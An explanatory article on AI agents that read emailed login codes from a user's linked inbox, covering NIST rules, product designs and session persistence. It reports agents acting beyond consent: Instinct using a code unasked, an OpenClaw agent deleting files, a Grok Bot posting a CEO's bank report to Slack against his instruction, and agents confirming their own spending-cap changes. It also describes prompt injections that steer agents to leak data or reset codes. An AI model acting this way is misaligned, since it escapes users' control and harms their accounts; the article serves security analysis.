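# AI agents that read one-time login codes from a linked inbox: consent, scope and security

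## One-time codes, linked inboxes and web agents

Some consumer AI agents can operate websites for a user and read the user's email. Suppose someone links an inbox to such an agent and asks it to change a delivery date on a shop's website. The shop's login page requires an email address and sends a six-digit code there to check that the account holder is signing in. The agent can open the message, copy the code into the page and change the date, and the user may never notice that a login took place.

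The user gave the agent access to the inbox, the shop sent the login code to the right address, and the agent entered the correct code. Nobody broke into anything, but the shop knows less than it assumes about who is logging in.

### What a one-time code is evidence of

Security engineers sort login evidence into three kinds, or factors: something a person knows (a password), something a person has (a phone, a hardware key) and something a person is (a fingerprint, a face). The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) use these factors to define three levels of assurance for logins. One factor is enough for the lowest level. The middle level requires two different factors, and the highest also requires a cryptographic key that cannot leave its device. A fingerprint or face counts only when used with a physical device.

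A one-time code is meant to show that the person logging in has a device registered with the site. The site sends a random number to that device over a second channel and waits for someone to enter it on the login page. Whoever enters it presumably controls the second channel. NIST calls this out-of-band authentication and requires that the code have at least six random digits, work only once, and expire after ten minutes, with a limit on wrong guesses.

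NIST also says a login process shows "authentication intent" if the person has to respond explicitly to each request. This is meant to make it harder for software to use someone's login device without their knowledge. Typing in a code counts as such a response. NIST no longer accepts a design in which the user compares two codes and taps to approve, because people tapped without comparing, sometimes to stop a flood of requests from an attacker. The two channels may end on the same device, but the device must not leak information from one to the other "without the claimant's participation" (the claimant is the person logging in).

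An agent that reads a code in the inbox and types it into the browser carries information between the channels in this way. The user arguably participated by asking for the errand, but that request is evidence from before the login, when the user may not have known the errand would involve one.

### Emailed codes and their relatives

Not every code lands in an inbox, and the differences decide which logins an agent with a linked inbox can complete.

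Anyone who can read a mailbox can read the codes emailed to it, on any device and through any program. The mobile network delivers an SMS code to the SIM card registered for the phone number, so access to the mailbox alone does not reveal it. However, attackers sometimes persuade a mobile operator to redirect a victim's number. Codes sent over the telephone network are currently the only method on NIST's "restricted" list. A service may use them if it offers an unrestricted alternative, warns its users of the risk and keeps a plan for moving away from them.

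An authenticator app computes login codes itself, so there is no message for an agent to find. According to NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the app and the site share a secret key from the day of setup. Each independently combines that key with a changing value, either the current time or a counter, to compute the same short code. The site then compares its code with the one the user types.

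An emailed login link contains a secret in its web address, so the user clicks the link instead of typing a code. Like an emailed code, it shows only control of the mailbox, but it can be harder for an agent to handle. In October 2026, a user asked Grok Bot, an agent from one of Elon Musk's companies, to sign up for three AI services with the bot's own email address. According to *验证码拦不住个人Agent了* (2026), from the Chinese technology column 字母榜, the Perplexity sign-up worked, but the email from Claude contained only a login button and the bot failed to get the link behind it.

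A passkey does away with the secret that a person can read and copy. The user's device or password manager keeps a private key, the site keeps the matching public key, and at login the device signs a fresh challenge from the site. The key works only for the web domain that the user created it for, a property called origin binding, so a fake site gets nothing useful. NIST accordingly counts this kind of login as resistant to phishing. It denies that label to every code that a person types in, however the code arrived, because an impostor site can take the code and pass it on to the real site while it is still valid. (Whether an agent could hold a passkey of its own is a separate matter.)

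### Why the inbox matters more than other accounts

Most sites let users reset a forgotten password by email. Meta's *Designing Account Security Across Our Apps* (2022) describes the email address or phone number on file as the primary channel for delivering password reset links. The company adds that attackers target these contact points to reset passwords on a victim's other accounts, including banking and social media. Someone who breaks into a shop account can see and place orders at that shop, but someone who breaks into the inbox can request password resets there and at other sites, and old emails will usually show which sites to try.

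When a site emails both password reset links and login codes, anyone who controls the mailbox can pass both steps of a two-factor login. They can click "forgot password", set a new password through the emailed link, log in with it and collect the code from the same mailbox. The two steps are meant to check something the user knows and something the user holds, but both depend on control of the mailbox. NIST calls recovery the weak point in many authentication mechanisms and considers it essential that nobody can use one factor to obtain an authenticator of another. A site that sends both reset links and login codes to one mailbox breaks this rule, even if its settings page describes the login as two-factor.

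An agent with a browser and full read access to the mailbox is in the same position as that person, but what it does depends on the limits its maker has built in.

### What NIST allows by email

The current text is revision 4 of the guideline, SP 800-63B, which on 1 August 2025 superseded the edition by Grassi, Fenton and colleagues, also titled *Digital Identity Guidelines*. Its wording on email is blunt. Email "SHALL NOT" serve for out-of-band authentication, and the capitals mark a strict requirement. NIST gives three reasons:

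- A password alone may be enough to open the mailbox.
- Someone may intercept the message in transit or at a mail server along the way.
- An attacker may reroute the mail, for instance by tampering with the Domain Name System, the directory that turns domain names into network addresses.

The first reason matters most for agents. If a password alone opens the mailbox, an emailed code proves only that someone knows a second password. That is still something known, so it adds no second factor. The code proves even less when an agent has access, because the agent's software can open the mailbox with a stored token, without anyone knowing or typing anything at login.

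NIST exempts two uses of email from the ban because it does not consider either one authentication. A site may email a confirmation code or link to check that an address works. IDPro, an association of identity professionals, gives the example of Reddit, which sends new users a link that works once. A site may also email a recovery code to a user who can no longer log in. An emailed recovery code may stay valid for up to 24 hours, compared with ten minutes for one sent by text message or voice call. One emailed code can be enough to recover an account that supports only single-factor login. For an account that supports two factors, NIST requires two recovery codes obtained by different methods, one code plus an authenticator that the account already recognizes, or a repeat of the original identity check.

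NIST bans email for logins but allows it for recovery, which may seem inconsistent because recovery gives more control over an account. The other recovery rules partly explain the difference. Stronger accounts need a second proof, and every recovery triggers a notice to the user. If the account has no electronic address on file other than the mailbox that received the code, a notice must also go to a postal address. Recovery is also rare. Most people have many single-factor accounts, though, and for these the apparent inconsistency remains.

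NIST writes for government services and the organizations that run logins for them. Shops and streaming services don't have to follow the ban, and emailed login codes are widely used. In September 2026, Google began adding a "Copy code" button below the subject line in Gmail's phone apps, so that people can copy a code without opening the message (Keverenge, *Gmail just made copying 2FA codes much less annoying*, 2026). This doesn't show how many sites email codes, but it suggests the practice is common.

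### The agent's side of the arrangement

A web agent is an AI system that operates websites for a user by reading pages, clicking and typing. To read the user's mail, it needs either a browser in which the user has signed in to the mailbox or a connector, a software link that lets the agent read or change data in another service.

Connectors usually rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one application access to part of an account at another service without sharing the password. The user approves the request on a page run by the account provider, such as Google, which then issues the application an access token. This approval is called the OAuth grant, and its scope is the named set of permissions it gives, such as reading or sending mail. The token can keep working long after the user has closed the application, so NIST forbids services to treat the token alone as a sign that the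 user is present.

Once a login succeeds, the site keeps the user signed in. The browser usually stores this saved session in a cookie, a small piece of data it sends with each later request. While the session lasts, the site requires no new password or code, so one emailed code can give access for many visits.

A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in a webpage or email and that an agent follows as if it were an instruction. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), an attacker puts a command in an invisible part of a webpage, and the agent responds by sharing private data from a connector.

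### How agents came to have both a browser and an inbox

OpenAI published that launch text on 17 July 2025. Until then it had offered two separate tools, Operator, which clicked and typed on websites, and deep research, which gathered and summarized information. ChatGPT agent merged them and could also use connectors, including one for Gmail. The product could therefore both browse the web and read mail, but OpenAI did not have it use the inbox to log in to websites. The connector could summarize the day's mail, while signing in required the user to take over the agent's browser and type the password, which is known as manual login. OpenAI said that it neither collected nor stored what the user typed. Cookies remained afterwards under each site's own policy. OpenAI also advised users to disable connectors that a task did not need, which implies that combining the browser with connectors carried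 its own risks.

Over the following year, agents moved from single tasks towards ongoing access. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026, the date of MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). It could run tasks on a schedule or in response to events, using connected apps and a browser. One of OpenAI's examples, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, was updating a presentation whenever new feedback arrived by email. An agent like this may be working while its user is asleep, which makes manual login much less practical.

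Developers had meanwhile adopted OpenClaw, and some trusted the agent with their email and computers, with mixed results. Summer Yue of Meta gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and then watched it delete files from her Mac. Axios recalled the episode in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), published the day Meta released its own agent.

That same day, 8 September 2026, *Claude Can Now Send And Reply To Your Gmail* (Hawkins, 2026) described a new Gmail integration for Anthropic's assistant. Meta's agent, Muse, was the larger step, because Meta aimed it at people with no technical experience and gave most of it away free. Muse runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud, with a browser that the user can watch, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Users can link Gmail and other services, according to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls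 out AI agent that can send emails and book travel*. Meta said in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that users choose whether Muse only reads their mail or also sends it. A second system, Sentinel, checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet and asks the user for permission when needed.

AI agents differ in how they handle login codes sent to a linked inbox. According to 字母榜, Meta said at launch that Muse's mail connector filters out one-time codes, password reset links and login links so that the agent cannot use them to enter the user's other accounts. Grok Bot reads login codes from a linked Gmail or Outlook account. OpenAI's personal agent, Dot, at first left emailed codes to the user. In late September, one person found that Dot stopped at such a code even though it had access to the inbox. On 8 November 2026, James Sun of OpenAI announced that Dot could now use these codes. It asks first,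 and the user can allow it once or let it fill in codes automatically from then on.

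## How an agent finds and enters an emailed code

Suppose a user tells an agent with a browser and a linked inbox, "I'm out tomorrow, move my parcel to Thursday." The courier offers no connector, so the agent has to use the courier's website, which requires a six-digit code sent by email to change a delivery.

### Moving a parcel, step by step

A web agent works in a loop. The model writes an instruction for a tool (open this page, click here, search the mail for this word), ordinary software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as text or a screenshot. The model uses the result to write the next instruction. According to TWiT's *What Is an AI Agent?* (2026), this continues until the job is done or the agent needs a decision from the user. The agent handles a login like any other step unless its maker has added a rule for logins.

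The model starts with the user's request and a list of tools. The request contains no tracking number, so the agent will probably search the inbox for the courier's dispatch email. This is a normal use of a linked inbox, and OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists tracking a package with details from a connected email account as an example task. The user may see a line such as "Searching Gmail". If the product asks for permission to use the mailbox, it probably asks at this point, when the user is thinking about a tracking number.

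The agent then opens the courier's site, enters the user's email address and presses "Send code", which starts the login and makes the courier send an email. The user's phone may show a message identical to the one they would get if a stranger had tried to sign in. A user who gave the agent its instruction an hour earlier may not connect the message with that instruction.

Agents may well run into login codes more often than their users do, because many sites require a code only when they don't recognize the device, and they rarely recognize an agent's computer in the cloud. In *Population Two Arrives*, Kevin Gosschalk describes a customer who has logged in from one phone for five years and now arrives, through an agent, on hardware and from a network address that the site has never seen. Gosschalk's company, Arkose Labs, sells bot detection and gains from drawing attention to this, but the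 device and address are unfamiliar because the agent's browser runs in the cloud.

The page now reads "We have sent you a six-digit code". To get the parcel moved, the agent can ask the user for the code, hand the browser over to the user, or search the inbox. Searching the inbox is the fastest option and the only one that works while the user is asleep or in a meeting, so an agent built to finish errands will tend to choose it unless a rule or filter blocks it.

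If the agent searches, it sends the connector a query, perhaps the courier's name and the word "code", limited to the last few minutes. The connector returns a list of senders, subjects and opening lines, or sometimes whole messages. Many services put the code in the subject or first sentence, so the agent can often read it without opening the email. If nothing has arrived, the agent waits and searches again.

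The agent has to choose the right message. Nylas' *Extract an OTP or 2FA code from an agent inbox*, a guide for developers, relies on two signals: the sender's domain matches the service, and the subject contains a word such as "code" or "verification". The guide is about mailboxes that belong to the agent. The same checks matter more in a personal inbox, which may hold codes from a bank, an employer and a pharmacy, but they can fail. Some companies send their mail through another firm's domain, and an agent that pressed "Send code" twice will find two genuine codes, the older of which may no longer work.

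Then the agent must pick the code out of the message, which may also contain a tracking number, a postcode and a telephone number. A language model can usually tell which number is the code from the surrounding sentence. The user sees at most a second "Searching Gmail" line, identical to the first.

The agent types the six digits and presses "Continue". The site checks them against the code it sent and, if they match, opens the account page. If the login form has a "Remember this device" box, the agent decides whether to tick it, which can affect how long it stays signed in. The code is now in the model's context and may also be in any record the product keeps of the task.

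After logging in, the agent reaches the delivery date, and the product may ask the user to confirm the change. OpenAI says ChatGPT is designed to ask before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a real-world commitment. It's debatable whether rescheduling a parcel qualifies. If it does, the user confirms Thursday, but the agent has already logged in and the question doesn't cover the login. Someone watching the whole task would then have seen two mail searches and one question about a date.

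### The routes to the code

The parcel example used a mail connector, where the agent sends a query and receives messages as data. Within the scope the user approved, a connector can usually reach years of old mail as well as the new message. It works even when the user's devices are off, but the user can watch little beyond an entry in the task's activity list. The agent's maker controls the connector, so it can improve safety by removing messages from the results before the model receives them. Meta's filter for codes and reset links, announced with Muse, works at this stage.

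An agent can also open webmail in its browser. It can then do anything the page allows, including sending and deleting mail and changing settings, because OAuth scopes don't limit what a signed-in browser can do. A user who is looking can also see more of what the agent does, because the inbox appears on the screen and opening a message marks it as read. A filter inside a connector doesn't affect webmail, so the maker would need a second filter on what the browser shows to the model to keep codes from the agent.

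An agent can open a user's webmail only if the browser it works in is signed in to that account. ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps its own cookies and does not use the logins on the user's device, so the user would have to sign in to webmail there. The browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app is also separate from the user's own browser, but OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* points users to a Chrome extension for tasks that need their existing profile, with its cookies, open tabs and signed-in sessions. If a user who keeps Gmail open in Chrome uses this extension, the agent can reach the inbox without a connector. The same is true of agents that work in the user's everyday browser, such as Gemini in Chrome and Perplexity's Comet.

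Notifications are a third route. Phones and computers show the first words of a new message in a banner, and those words often include the code. An agent that can read the screen or the notification list can copy the code from there. It sees only messages that arrive while it is watching, but these include text messages, which an agent with only mailbox access can't read. Instinct, an invite-only assistant from Spear Street Technology, may have this kind of access. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) covers Mac and mobile apps as well as the assistant itself, and Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox* says testers have described a product that can connect to messages and screen contents. The user sees the same banner as the agent, but nothing in the mailbox shows that the agent copied the code.

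Developers have a fourth route, in tools made to fetch codes.

### Asking is a design choice

Nylas, a company that gives software access to email accounts, wrote its commands for retrieving login codes for people who test websites automatically. A test program that signs up for an account gets stuck when the site emails a code, because the program can't open Gmail. The command `nylas otp get` scans recent messages, finds the code and copies it to the clipboard. The `--raw` option prints only the digits, so a script can pass them to the next step. Nylas's sample script starts a sign-up, waits three seconds for the email, fetches the code and submits it. A second command, `nylas otp watch`, checks the mailbox repeatedly (every five seconds in Nylas's example) and prints new codes as they arrive.

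Nylas's commands work with Gmail, Microsoft 365, Exchange, Yahoo, iCloud and any server that supports IMAP, a common protocol for reading email. To find a code, Nylas looks for six-digit numbers, takes the sender into account and ignores anything older than a few minutes. If a message contains several numbers, it gives priority to the one closest to a phrase like "verification code" or "PIN".

None of Nylas' examples specifies which site the code is for. The command reads the active account and returns the latest code it finds. This hardly matters in a test mailbox, but in a personal inbox, a bank's code might arrive in the same minute as a courier's. A script that takes the newest code could then type the bank's code into the courier's page. Because the script runs with a stored key, nobody is there to notice the mistake.

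H Company makes web agents for developers. When its agent reaches a page that requires a code, it calls a function named `request_otp` and waits for a text response. By default, the function prompts the developer to type the code or link at the terminal. For unattended runs, the developer can supply a handler, a small program that gets the code some other way. The ready-made handler checks unread mail over IMAP, newest first, extracts the code or confirmation link, and marks the message as read so that a second attempt can't pick up a stale code. Other handlers could post a request in Slack or read text messages from a phone service.

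The agent calls the same function and receives a short string whether a person typed the code or a program found it. The developer decides between the two beforehand by including the handler or leaving it out. This makes H Company's tool useful evidence in arguments about consumer agents. It shows that a person can supply the code a task needs, although makers could present reading the inbox as necessary to finish the task. If an agent fetches the code unasked, either someone designed it to do so or nobody decided whether it should.

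H Company also separates using a code from reading a mailbox. The mail password stays on the developer's machine, and the agent receives only the extracted code or link, with no subjects, senders or message text. An agent set up like this could log in to the courier's site without seeing the rest of the inbox. The handler still needs full access to the mail, so the developer has to trust it, but it is a short program that does one job and doesn't treat text in emails as instructions. If the handler finds no code or link, the call fails with an error and the agent can retry or stop. A consumer product could offer the same arrangement, but for the parcel errand the agent would need another way to get the tracking number.

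Consumer agents can also have abilities they aren't permitted to use. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since retired, left logins to the user and captured no screenshots while the user typed. But OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* warned that a malicious comment on a website might direct the agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it elsewhere. That warning makes sense only if the agent could read such codes, so manual login was a rule OpenAI had set, not a limit on what the agent could do.

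### What the main agents do when a site requires a code

Any survey of these products goes out of date quickly. ChatGPT's cloud browser could not sign in to websites until 25 August 2026, when OpenAI added a login form, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*.

ChatGPT now stops at a login page and shows the user a form for the username, password and, if the site requires one, security code. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the web address and the live page. What the user types goes directly to the remote browser. OpenAI says the model can't see the username or password, and tells users never to paste security codes into the conversation.

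In the parcel errand, ChatGPT could take the tracking number from the linked inbox and then ask the user to fetch a login code from the same inbox. This handoff lets the user know that a login is taking place and where, though it looks clumsy. It can also fail. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that some sites' security measures prevented the login, and that at other times ChatGPT requested a manual takeover but the screen had frozen. Such failures give makers a practical reason to let the agent handle the code. Since November, OpenAI's Dot has been able to use emailed codes once the user agrees, so the company currently runs both designs.

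Claude can sign in through the password manager 1Password. Claude requests access, the user approves in 1Password's desktop app, and 1Password fills in the login on the page. 1Password says the secrets never reach the model and that the feature covers one-time codes saved with a login. 1Password can compute those codes itself, as an authenticator app does, but it doesn't supply the courier's code, which exists only in an email. Claude can also connect to Gmail, so it may be able to read the courier's message, but 1Password's protection doesn't cover how Claude treats a code it finds there.

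Muse can complete ordinary password logins without the user. When Gosschalk asked it to sign in to a United Airlines account, it opened its browser, filled in stored credentials and booked a flight. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explains that Meta designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack, so it keeps real credentials away from the part of the system that runs the agent. The filter on login codes fits that approach, because an emailed code is also a credential. If the filter works, a search for the courier's code through Meta's mail connector would find nothing, and the user would have to supply the code. Sheasha adds that Muse can write its own connectors for services that allow this. Anyone relying on Meta's filter would need to know whether it also covers mail that arrives through those connectors.

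TWiT's reviewer found that Muse users can tighten the settings further with an "Always ask" option for connected apps, which makes Muse check with them before every action, and a separate one for visiting websites. In the parcel errand, the first option would make Muse ask before each of the two mail searches, so the user could at least see that it was about to return to the inbox after opening the courier's site. Meta also promises a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do.

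Grok Bot can take codes from the linked inbox, but it doesn't always do so. In Creator Economy's *Instinct vs Grok Bot vs ChatGPT vs Hermes*, the product designer Peter Yang wanted one of his bots to monitor prices on Amazon, and Grok Bot had him enter his password and two-factor code into its cloud computer. Yang doesn't say how Amazon delivered the code, and the linked inbox wouldn't have helped if it came by text message. Grok Bot may also have used emailed codes only for some sites, or started using them later. Yang wrote that he would have typed the code on his own laptop without hesitation, but that doing so on a cloud computer felt wrong.

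**Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity Comet and OpenClaw** are harder to classify. The first two can often reach webmail because they work in the user's browser. OpenClaw can run on the user's own computer, and what it can access depends on the accounts and tools its owner has set up, so two users may see different behaviour at the same login page. For all three, access to the mailbox is weak evidence of what the agent does with a code, as ChatGPT agent showed.

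### Accounts of codes read without asking

There are few first-hand reports of a consumer agent taking a code from a user's inbox without being asked. The clearest candidate is from late summer 2026, when a tester, Anita Kirkovska, had the assistant Instinct book a restaurant through the reservation service Resy. Resy emailed a sign-up code, and Instinct took it from the inbox and finished the booking. Kirkovska posted that this worried her.

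Captain Compliance, which sells privacy software to businesses, retells the episode under a heading about agents acting without a confirmation step, but it doesn't say whether Instinct asked Kirkovska first. Her worry suggests that the step surprised her, and another tester, Katie Jacobs Stanton, reported that Instinct had sent an email on her behalf without checking. Instinct therefore probably used the code without asking Kirkovska, but the published account doesn't establish this. The code was also for signing up, so Instinct may have opened a new account in her name rather than logged in to an existing one.

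Yang had a different experience with the same product at around the same time. When he told Instinct to cancel a Google subscription, it asked him for his two-factor code. When that failed, it asked him to put his Google password in its vault, and then it cancelled the subscription. One explanation is that Instinct asks for a code only when it can't find one itself. Google would have little reason to send a login code to the Gmail account that the person is trying to enter, so Yang's code probably wasn't in the inbox. Two anecdotes can't confirm this, and Instinct may have changed between them. If the explanation is right, a user who has seen an agent ask for a code once can't assume that it will always ask.

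There may be few reports because the practice is rare, since several makers have chosen to block codes or ask the user first. But users also have nothing to report when a login goes smoothly. In the parcel errand, the user gets the right delivery date, and the only traces are an email they may never open and a line in an activity log. Captain Compliance advises companies to check whether such an assistant can read one-time codes, and whether it logs doing so, before employees connect it to work accounts.

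## What the code and the saved session let the agent do

A site with a two-step login checks a password and then emails a code, because a thief who has the password probably can't open the inbox. The site treats a correct code as a sign that the account holder is present and wants to log in. When an agent handles the login, the code still keeps out a stranger who has only a stolen password. But the agent can start the login and read the code while the user is asleep, so a correct code no longer shows that a person is present.

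An unexpected login code is often the first sign that somebody else is trying to get into an account. An agent that logs in to several sites a week adds codes to the inbox that the user didn't personally request. People who get used to such messages will probably stop reading them and miss that warning.

### What else the site requires

How much the agent gains from the inbox depends on the job the code does at each site.

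At some sites, **the emailed code is the whole login**. The agent has the user's email address and can read the latest message, so it can open every account of this kind that uses the address, including ones the user has never mentioned. Someone who links an inbox to get newsletter summaries has also given the agent the technical means to enter a shop account they last used three years ago, and only the filters and rules set by the agent's maker prevent it from doing so.

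At other sites **the code follows a password**, so access to the inbox is not enough to log in. If the agent has the password, the user usually typed it, stored it in the product or let a browser fill it in, and so has made some decision about that site. They may not have decided to let the agent read the code. A person who stores their energy supplier's password with an agent could reasonably expect the agent to ask them for the code at each login, and may have stored the password only for that reason. If the agent fetches the code itself, the site still checks both, but the user supplied only the password, perhaps months ago.

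The agent gets the widest access when **the code resets a password**. Because accounts are usually recovered through the inbox, a reset can open accounts the user never linked, including ones whose passwords they deliberately kept from the agent. This can happen without an attacker. Suppose a user tells an agent to cancel a magazine subscription, and the agent reaches a password field it can't fill, with a "Forgot password?" link below it. People often click that link to get on with what they were doing, and an agent built to finish errands has the same reason to click it.

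A password reset changes more than a login does. The old password stops working, the user may be signed out on their phone, and the new password is wherever the agent put it. The user will eventually notice a reset, but may not notice an agent entering a login code. Sites can prevent a reset through email alone by requiring something from outside the mailbox, such as a code from an authenticator app, before they accept a new password. On sites that don't, keeping the password from the agent protects the account only as long as the agent doesn't use the reset link.

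### A wallet that opens with an emailed code

Circle, which issues the dollar-linked digital currency USDC, offers wallets that AI agents can pay from. Its documentation describes the whole login process, in which an emailed code protects the money in the wallet.

Circle's login uses an emailed code instead of a password. The user runs a login command with an email address, and Circle sends the code there. Entering it opens a session and creates the wallets. An agent that can use the session can transfer USDC, move it between blockchains or pay for services. Circle also provides a version of the login for scripts and agents that can't respond to prompts. One command sends the email and returns a request number, and another submits that number with the code. Software can run both commands, so the only step that may require a person is getting the code from the mailbox.

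In May 2026, Circle described inbox access as a way to remove that requirement. By default, only the user received the code, but an agent with inbox access could "authenticate on your behalf" and perform every wallet operation. Circle also wrote that an agent could operate the wallet only with access to the email address, but the same page explained how users could enter the code themselves.

In May, Circle presented inbox access as an option for letting an agent into the wallet. By October it had reversed its advice, although the risk was the same. "Never give an AI agent unrestricted access to your email account," it now warns, because anyone who can read the inbox can log in to the wallet and change its spending policies. It tells users to enter the code themselves.

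The warning was needed because an agent that reads the user's mailbox can confirm changes to the spending limit meant to restrain it. By default, Circle caps the wallet at 100 USDC (about $100) a month and rejects requests that go over. Users can set their own caps per transaction, day, week and month, and can restrict which addresses receive money. Each new rule requires a second emailed code, which goes to the same mailbox as the code that opens the wallet. If the agent can read that mailbox, the cap holds only as long as the agent doesn't try to raise it. In *I-HITL*, a paper from Cornell Tech and Yale published in October, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found that some agents with inbox access could confirm changes that a person was supposed to confirm. They report that Circle added its warning after they disclosed this.

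The cap works much better when the agent can't read the mailbox. Circle enforces it, so an agent can't exceed it by forgetting or misreading an instruction. With the default cap, an agent that has a session but no inbox access could send about $100 in a month. However, an outside party that the user has already allowed to draw on the wallet can still do so without passing Circle's checks. A user who wants an agent to read their ordinary mail could probably get the same protection by registering the wallet to a separate email address whose inbox the agent can't read.

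### Ten minutes and 28 days

A Circle login request expires after 10 minutes and works once, but the session it opens lasts 28 days. Most of the protection around one-time codes covers those first 10 minutes. A mistaken login in that time gives the agent access to the wallet for the full 28 days, unless somebody runs the logout command.

In May the session lasted seven days, about 1,000 times as long as the same ten minutes. Circle then quadrupled the session's length over roughly the same months in which it toughened its warning. These changes conflict, but there is a case for making them together, because a user who types every code personally now does so about 13 times a year instead of 52 and has less reason to hand the job to the agent.

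Websites generally work the same way, though they set their own session lengths. The cookie that keeps a user signed in contains a long random string tied to the account, and the site treats whoever sends it as the account holder. Notebookcheck points out that, with ChatGPT's cloud browser, the cookie is enough to enter an account without the password or the second factor. A stronger login makes little difference, because a user who signs in with a passkey usually gets a cookie as well.

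Once an agent is in an account, it can do the same things whether it or the user entered the code. If the user enters the courier's code and then hands over the page, the agent can still see past deliveries and saved addresses, and can redirect other parcels. The advantage of manual login is that the user knows the account is open, and the agent can't get back in alone once the session ends.

Unlinking the inbox stops the agent from collecting new codes, but it doesn't end existing sessions, because the site has already accepted the old code and doesn't need to check the mailbox again. A user who links an inbox for one afternoon may leave an agent signed in at several sites for weeks.

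### How ChatGPT Work stays signed in

When OpenAI introduced the cloud browser for ChatGPT Work in July 2026, it worked only on public pages. It accepted no credentials and used no password manager, and the task stopped if a site required a login. The browser could save cookies, but OpenAI said these did not let it sign in anywhere.

The August update changed this by adding the login form. Once the user has signed in, ChatGPT continues in that session, and OpenAI says the authentication "will persist for future tasks until it expires". In July, the examples on OpenAI's help page included tracking a package on a public page and finding an item in a nearby store. The page now also suggests signing in to a utility account to compare plans, and updating records in accounting software.

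OpenAI does not specify how long a login lasts, probably because each website sets its own limit. A shop may keep a customer signed in for months, while a bank may end the session after a few minutes of inactivity. By default, ChatGPT asks for permission before it opens a new website, and it is designed to ask before consequential actions such as payments. Neither rule clearly covers a return to a site where ChatGPT is already signed in. On a second errand at the utility company, ChatGPT may therefore start in the signed-in account without asking the user.

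Users can sign ChatGPT out of one site or all of them by deleting cookies in the cloud browser's settings. Signing out on a laptop often has no effect on the cloud browser, which keeps its own sessions. Some sites also let users sign out on all devices at once. This is more thorough because it ends the session at the site, while deleting cookies only removes the browser's copy.

### The cloud browser and the user's own

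A cloud browser starts with no accounts signed in. The agent can use only the accounts that someone signs in to there, with a password or an emailed code, so the emailed code matters a great deal. An agent that works in the user's everyday browser can use every account the user has left signed in. If the user logged in to the courier's site last week and ticked "Remember this device", the agent may be able to go straight to the delivery date. The courier sends no code in that case, so filtering codes out of the inbox wouldn't stop the agent.

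An agent in the user's everyday browser can reach more accounts than one in a cloud browser, but it usually stops when the user shuts the laptop, and the user may be watching. An agent in a cloud browser keeps working when the user's devices are off. Which is riskier depends on the user. For someone who stays signed in to everything, handing over the everyday browser is probably riskier, even though it involves no login.

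The browser inside OpenAI's desktop app falls between the two. It keeps its own sessions, but the user and ChatGPT see the same page. Watching the page is a reasonable but incomplete check on the agent. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that websites can offer ChatGPT their own tools, for example to update a shopping cart, and that these tools act through the user's signed-in session. Some may do things the page has no button for. The conversation lists the tools ChatGPT has used, so the user can check afterwards.

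### When a site checks again

A site can limit what a session allows by requiring new proof before certain steps. A shop may require the password again before a customer changes the email address on the account, and a bank may require a new code before it adds a payee. Circle's second code is one such check.

When a site asks for new proof of identity before a sensitive change, whether that stops an agent depends on where the proof comes from. A password the agent doesn't have will stop it, unless it can reset the password through the inbox. A code from an app on the user's phone will also stop it, if the agent can't read the phone. An emailed code won't stop an agent that can read the inbox. Sites that added emailed codes to protect sensitive changes may therefore have less protection than they think, and they can't easily tell which customers have linked an inbox to an agent.

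These checks also tend to cover changes and payments, but a signed-in visitor can normally read order histories, addresses and messages for as long as the session lasts. An agent that can only read here can still do harm if it can write somewhere else.

### The bank report in the company channel

Around the start of October 2026, Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, discovered that his AI agent had posted a report on his private finances to the company's Slack. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells the account he gave in Business Insider. Mac had set up a personal "CFO" agent, with read-only access to his bank accounts, to report on his finances every month. In a group chat with his agents called "My Personal Exec Team", he told it to send the report to nobody else. On its first monthly run, the agent posted his balance, savings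 and biggest expenses of the month in a Slack channel called "Exec-team".

The agent, a Grok Bot, posted under Mac's name. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, quotes Mac complaining that it posted "As me", and adds that the message detailed a home gym he was building in a barn, down to the septic tank drains. Mac's head of product thought Mac had posted the message by mistake, and wrote to say he thought Mac had meant to post the company's balance. Colleagues reading the Slack channel assumed Mac had sent the message because it came from his account, much as a site treats anyone who enters a correct code as the account holder.

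The leak involved neither an attacker nor a login code. Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and according to Heaton, all of them shared the same connections. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, traces the leak to the agents' shared cloud computer, which fits Heaton's explanation. Mac had made each connection himself, for a purpose he understood, but he had never decided that the agent with his bank data should be able to post to his work Slack. That access and the similar names led to the leak. The read-only setting kept the agent from moving money at the bank, as intended, but did not limit where the agent could send what it had read.

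Saved sessions can combine in the same way. After an agent uses a code to sign in to the courier's site, the session stays saved, and if a product's agents share one browser, an agent working on another errand next week may be able to use it. Giving each agent its own connections and cookies would prevent this, but the user would have to sign in more often. Mac disconnected everything, including Google, his calendars, banking and payments, rather than work out which agent needed what.

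### The case for giving the agent this access

Many users would say they want an agent to log in for them with emailed codes, because asking it to move a parcel means asking it to do whatever that takes. An agent that asks them for the code each time saves them little effort. Executives who give a human assistant access to their email presumably expect the assistant to handle the occasional login code.

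There is good evidence that people value this kind of access. *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity* (McAteer, 2026) describes five days with Grok Bot, the same product that Mac used. McAteer signed in to the support service Freshdesk through a work account and set up a bot that checks for new tickets every fifteen minutes. The bot needed no other setup, and McAteer considers that ease the real novelty of the product. A bot like this makes 96 checks a day, or 2,688 in 28 days. Nobody would use it if they had to supply a code for each check, so a long session is part of what the user asks for when the work is recurring.

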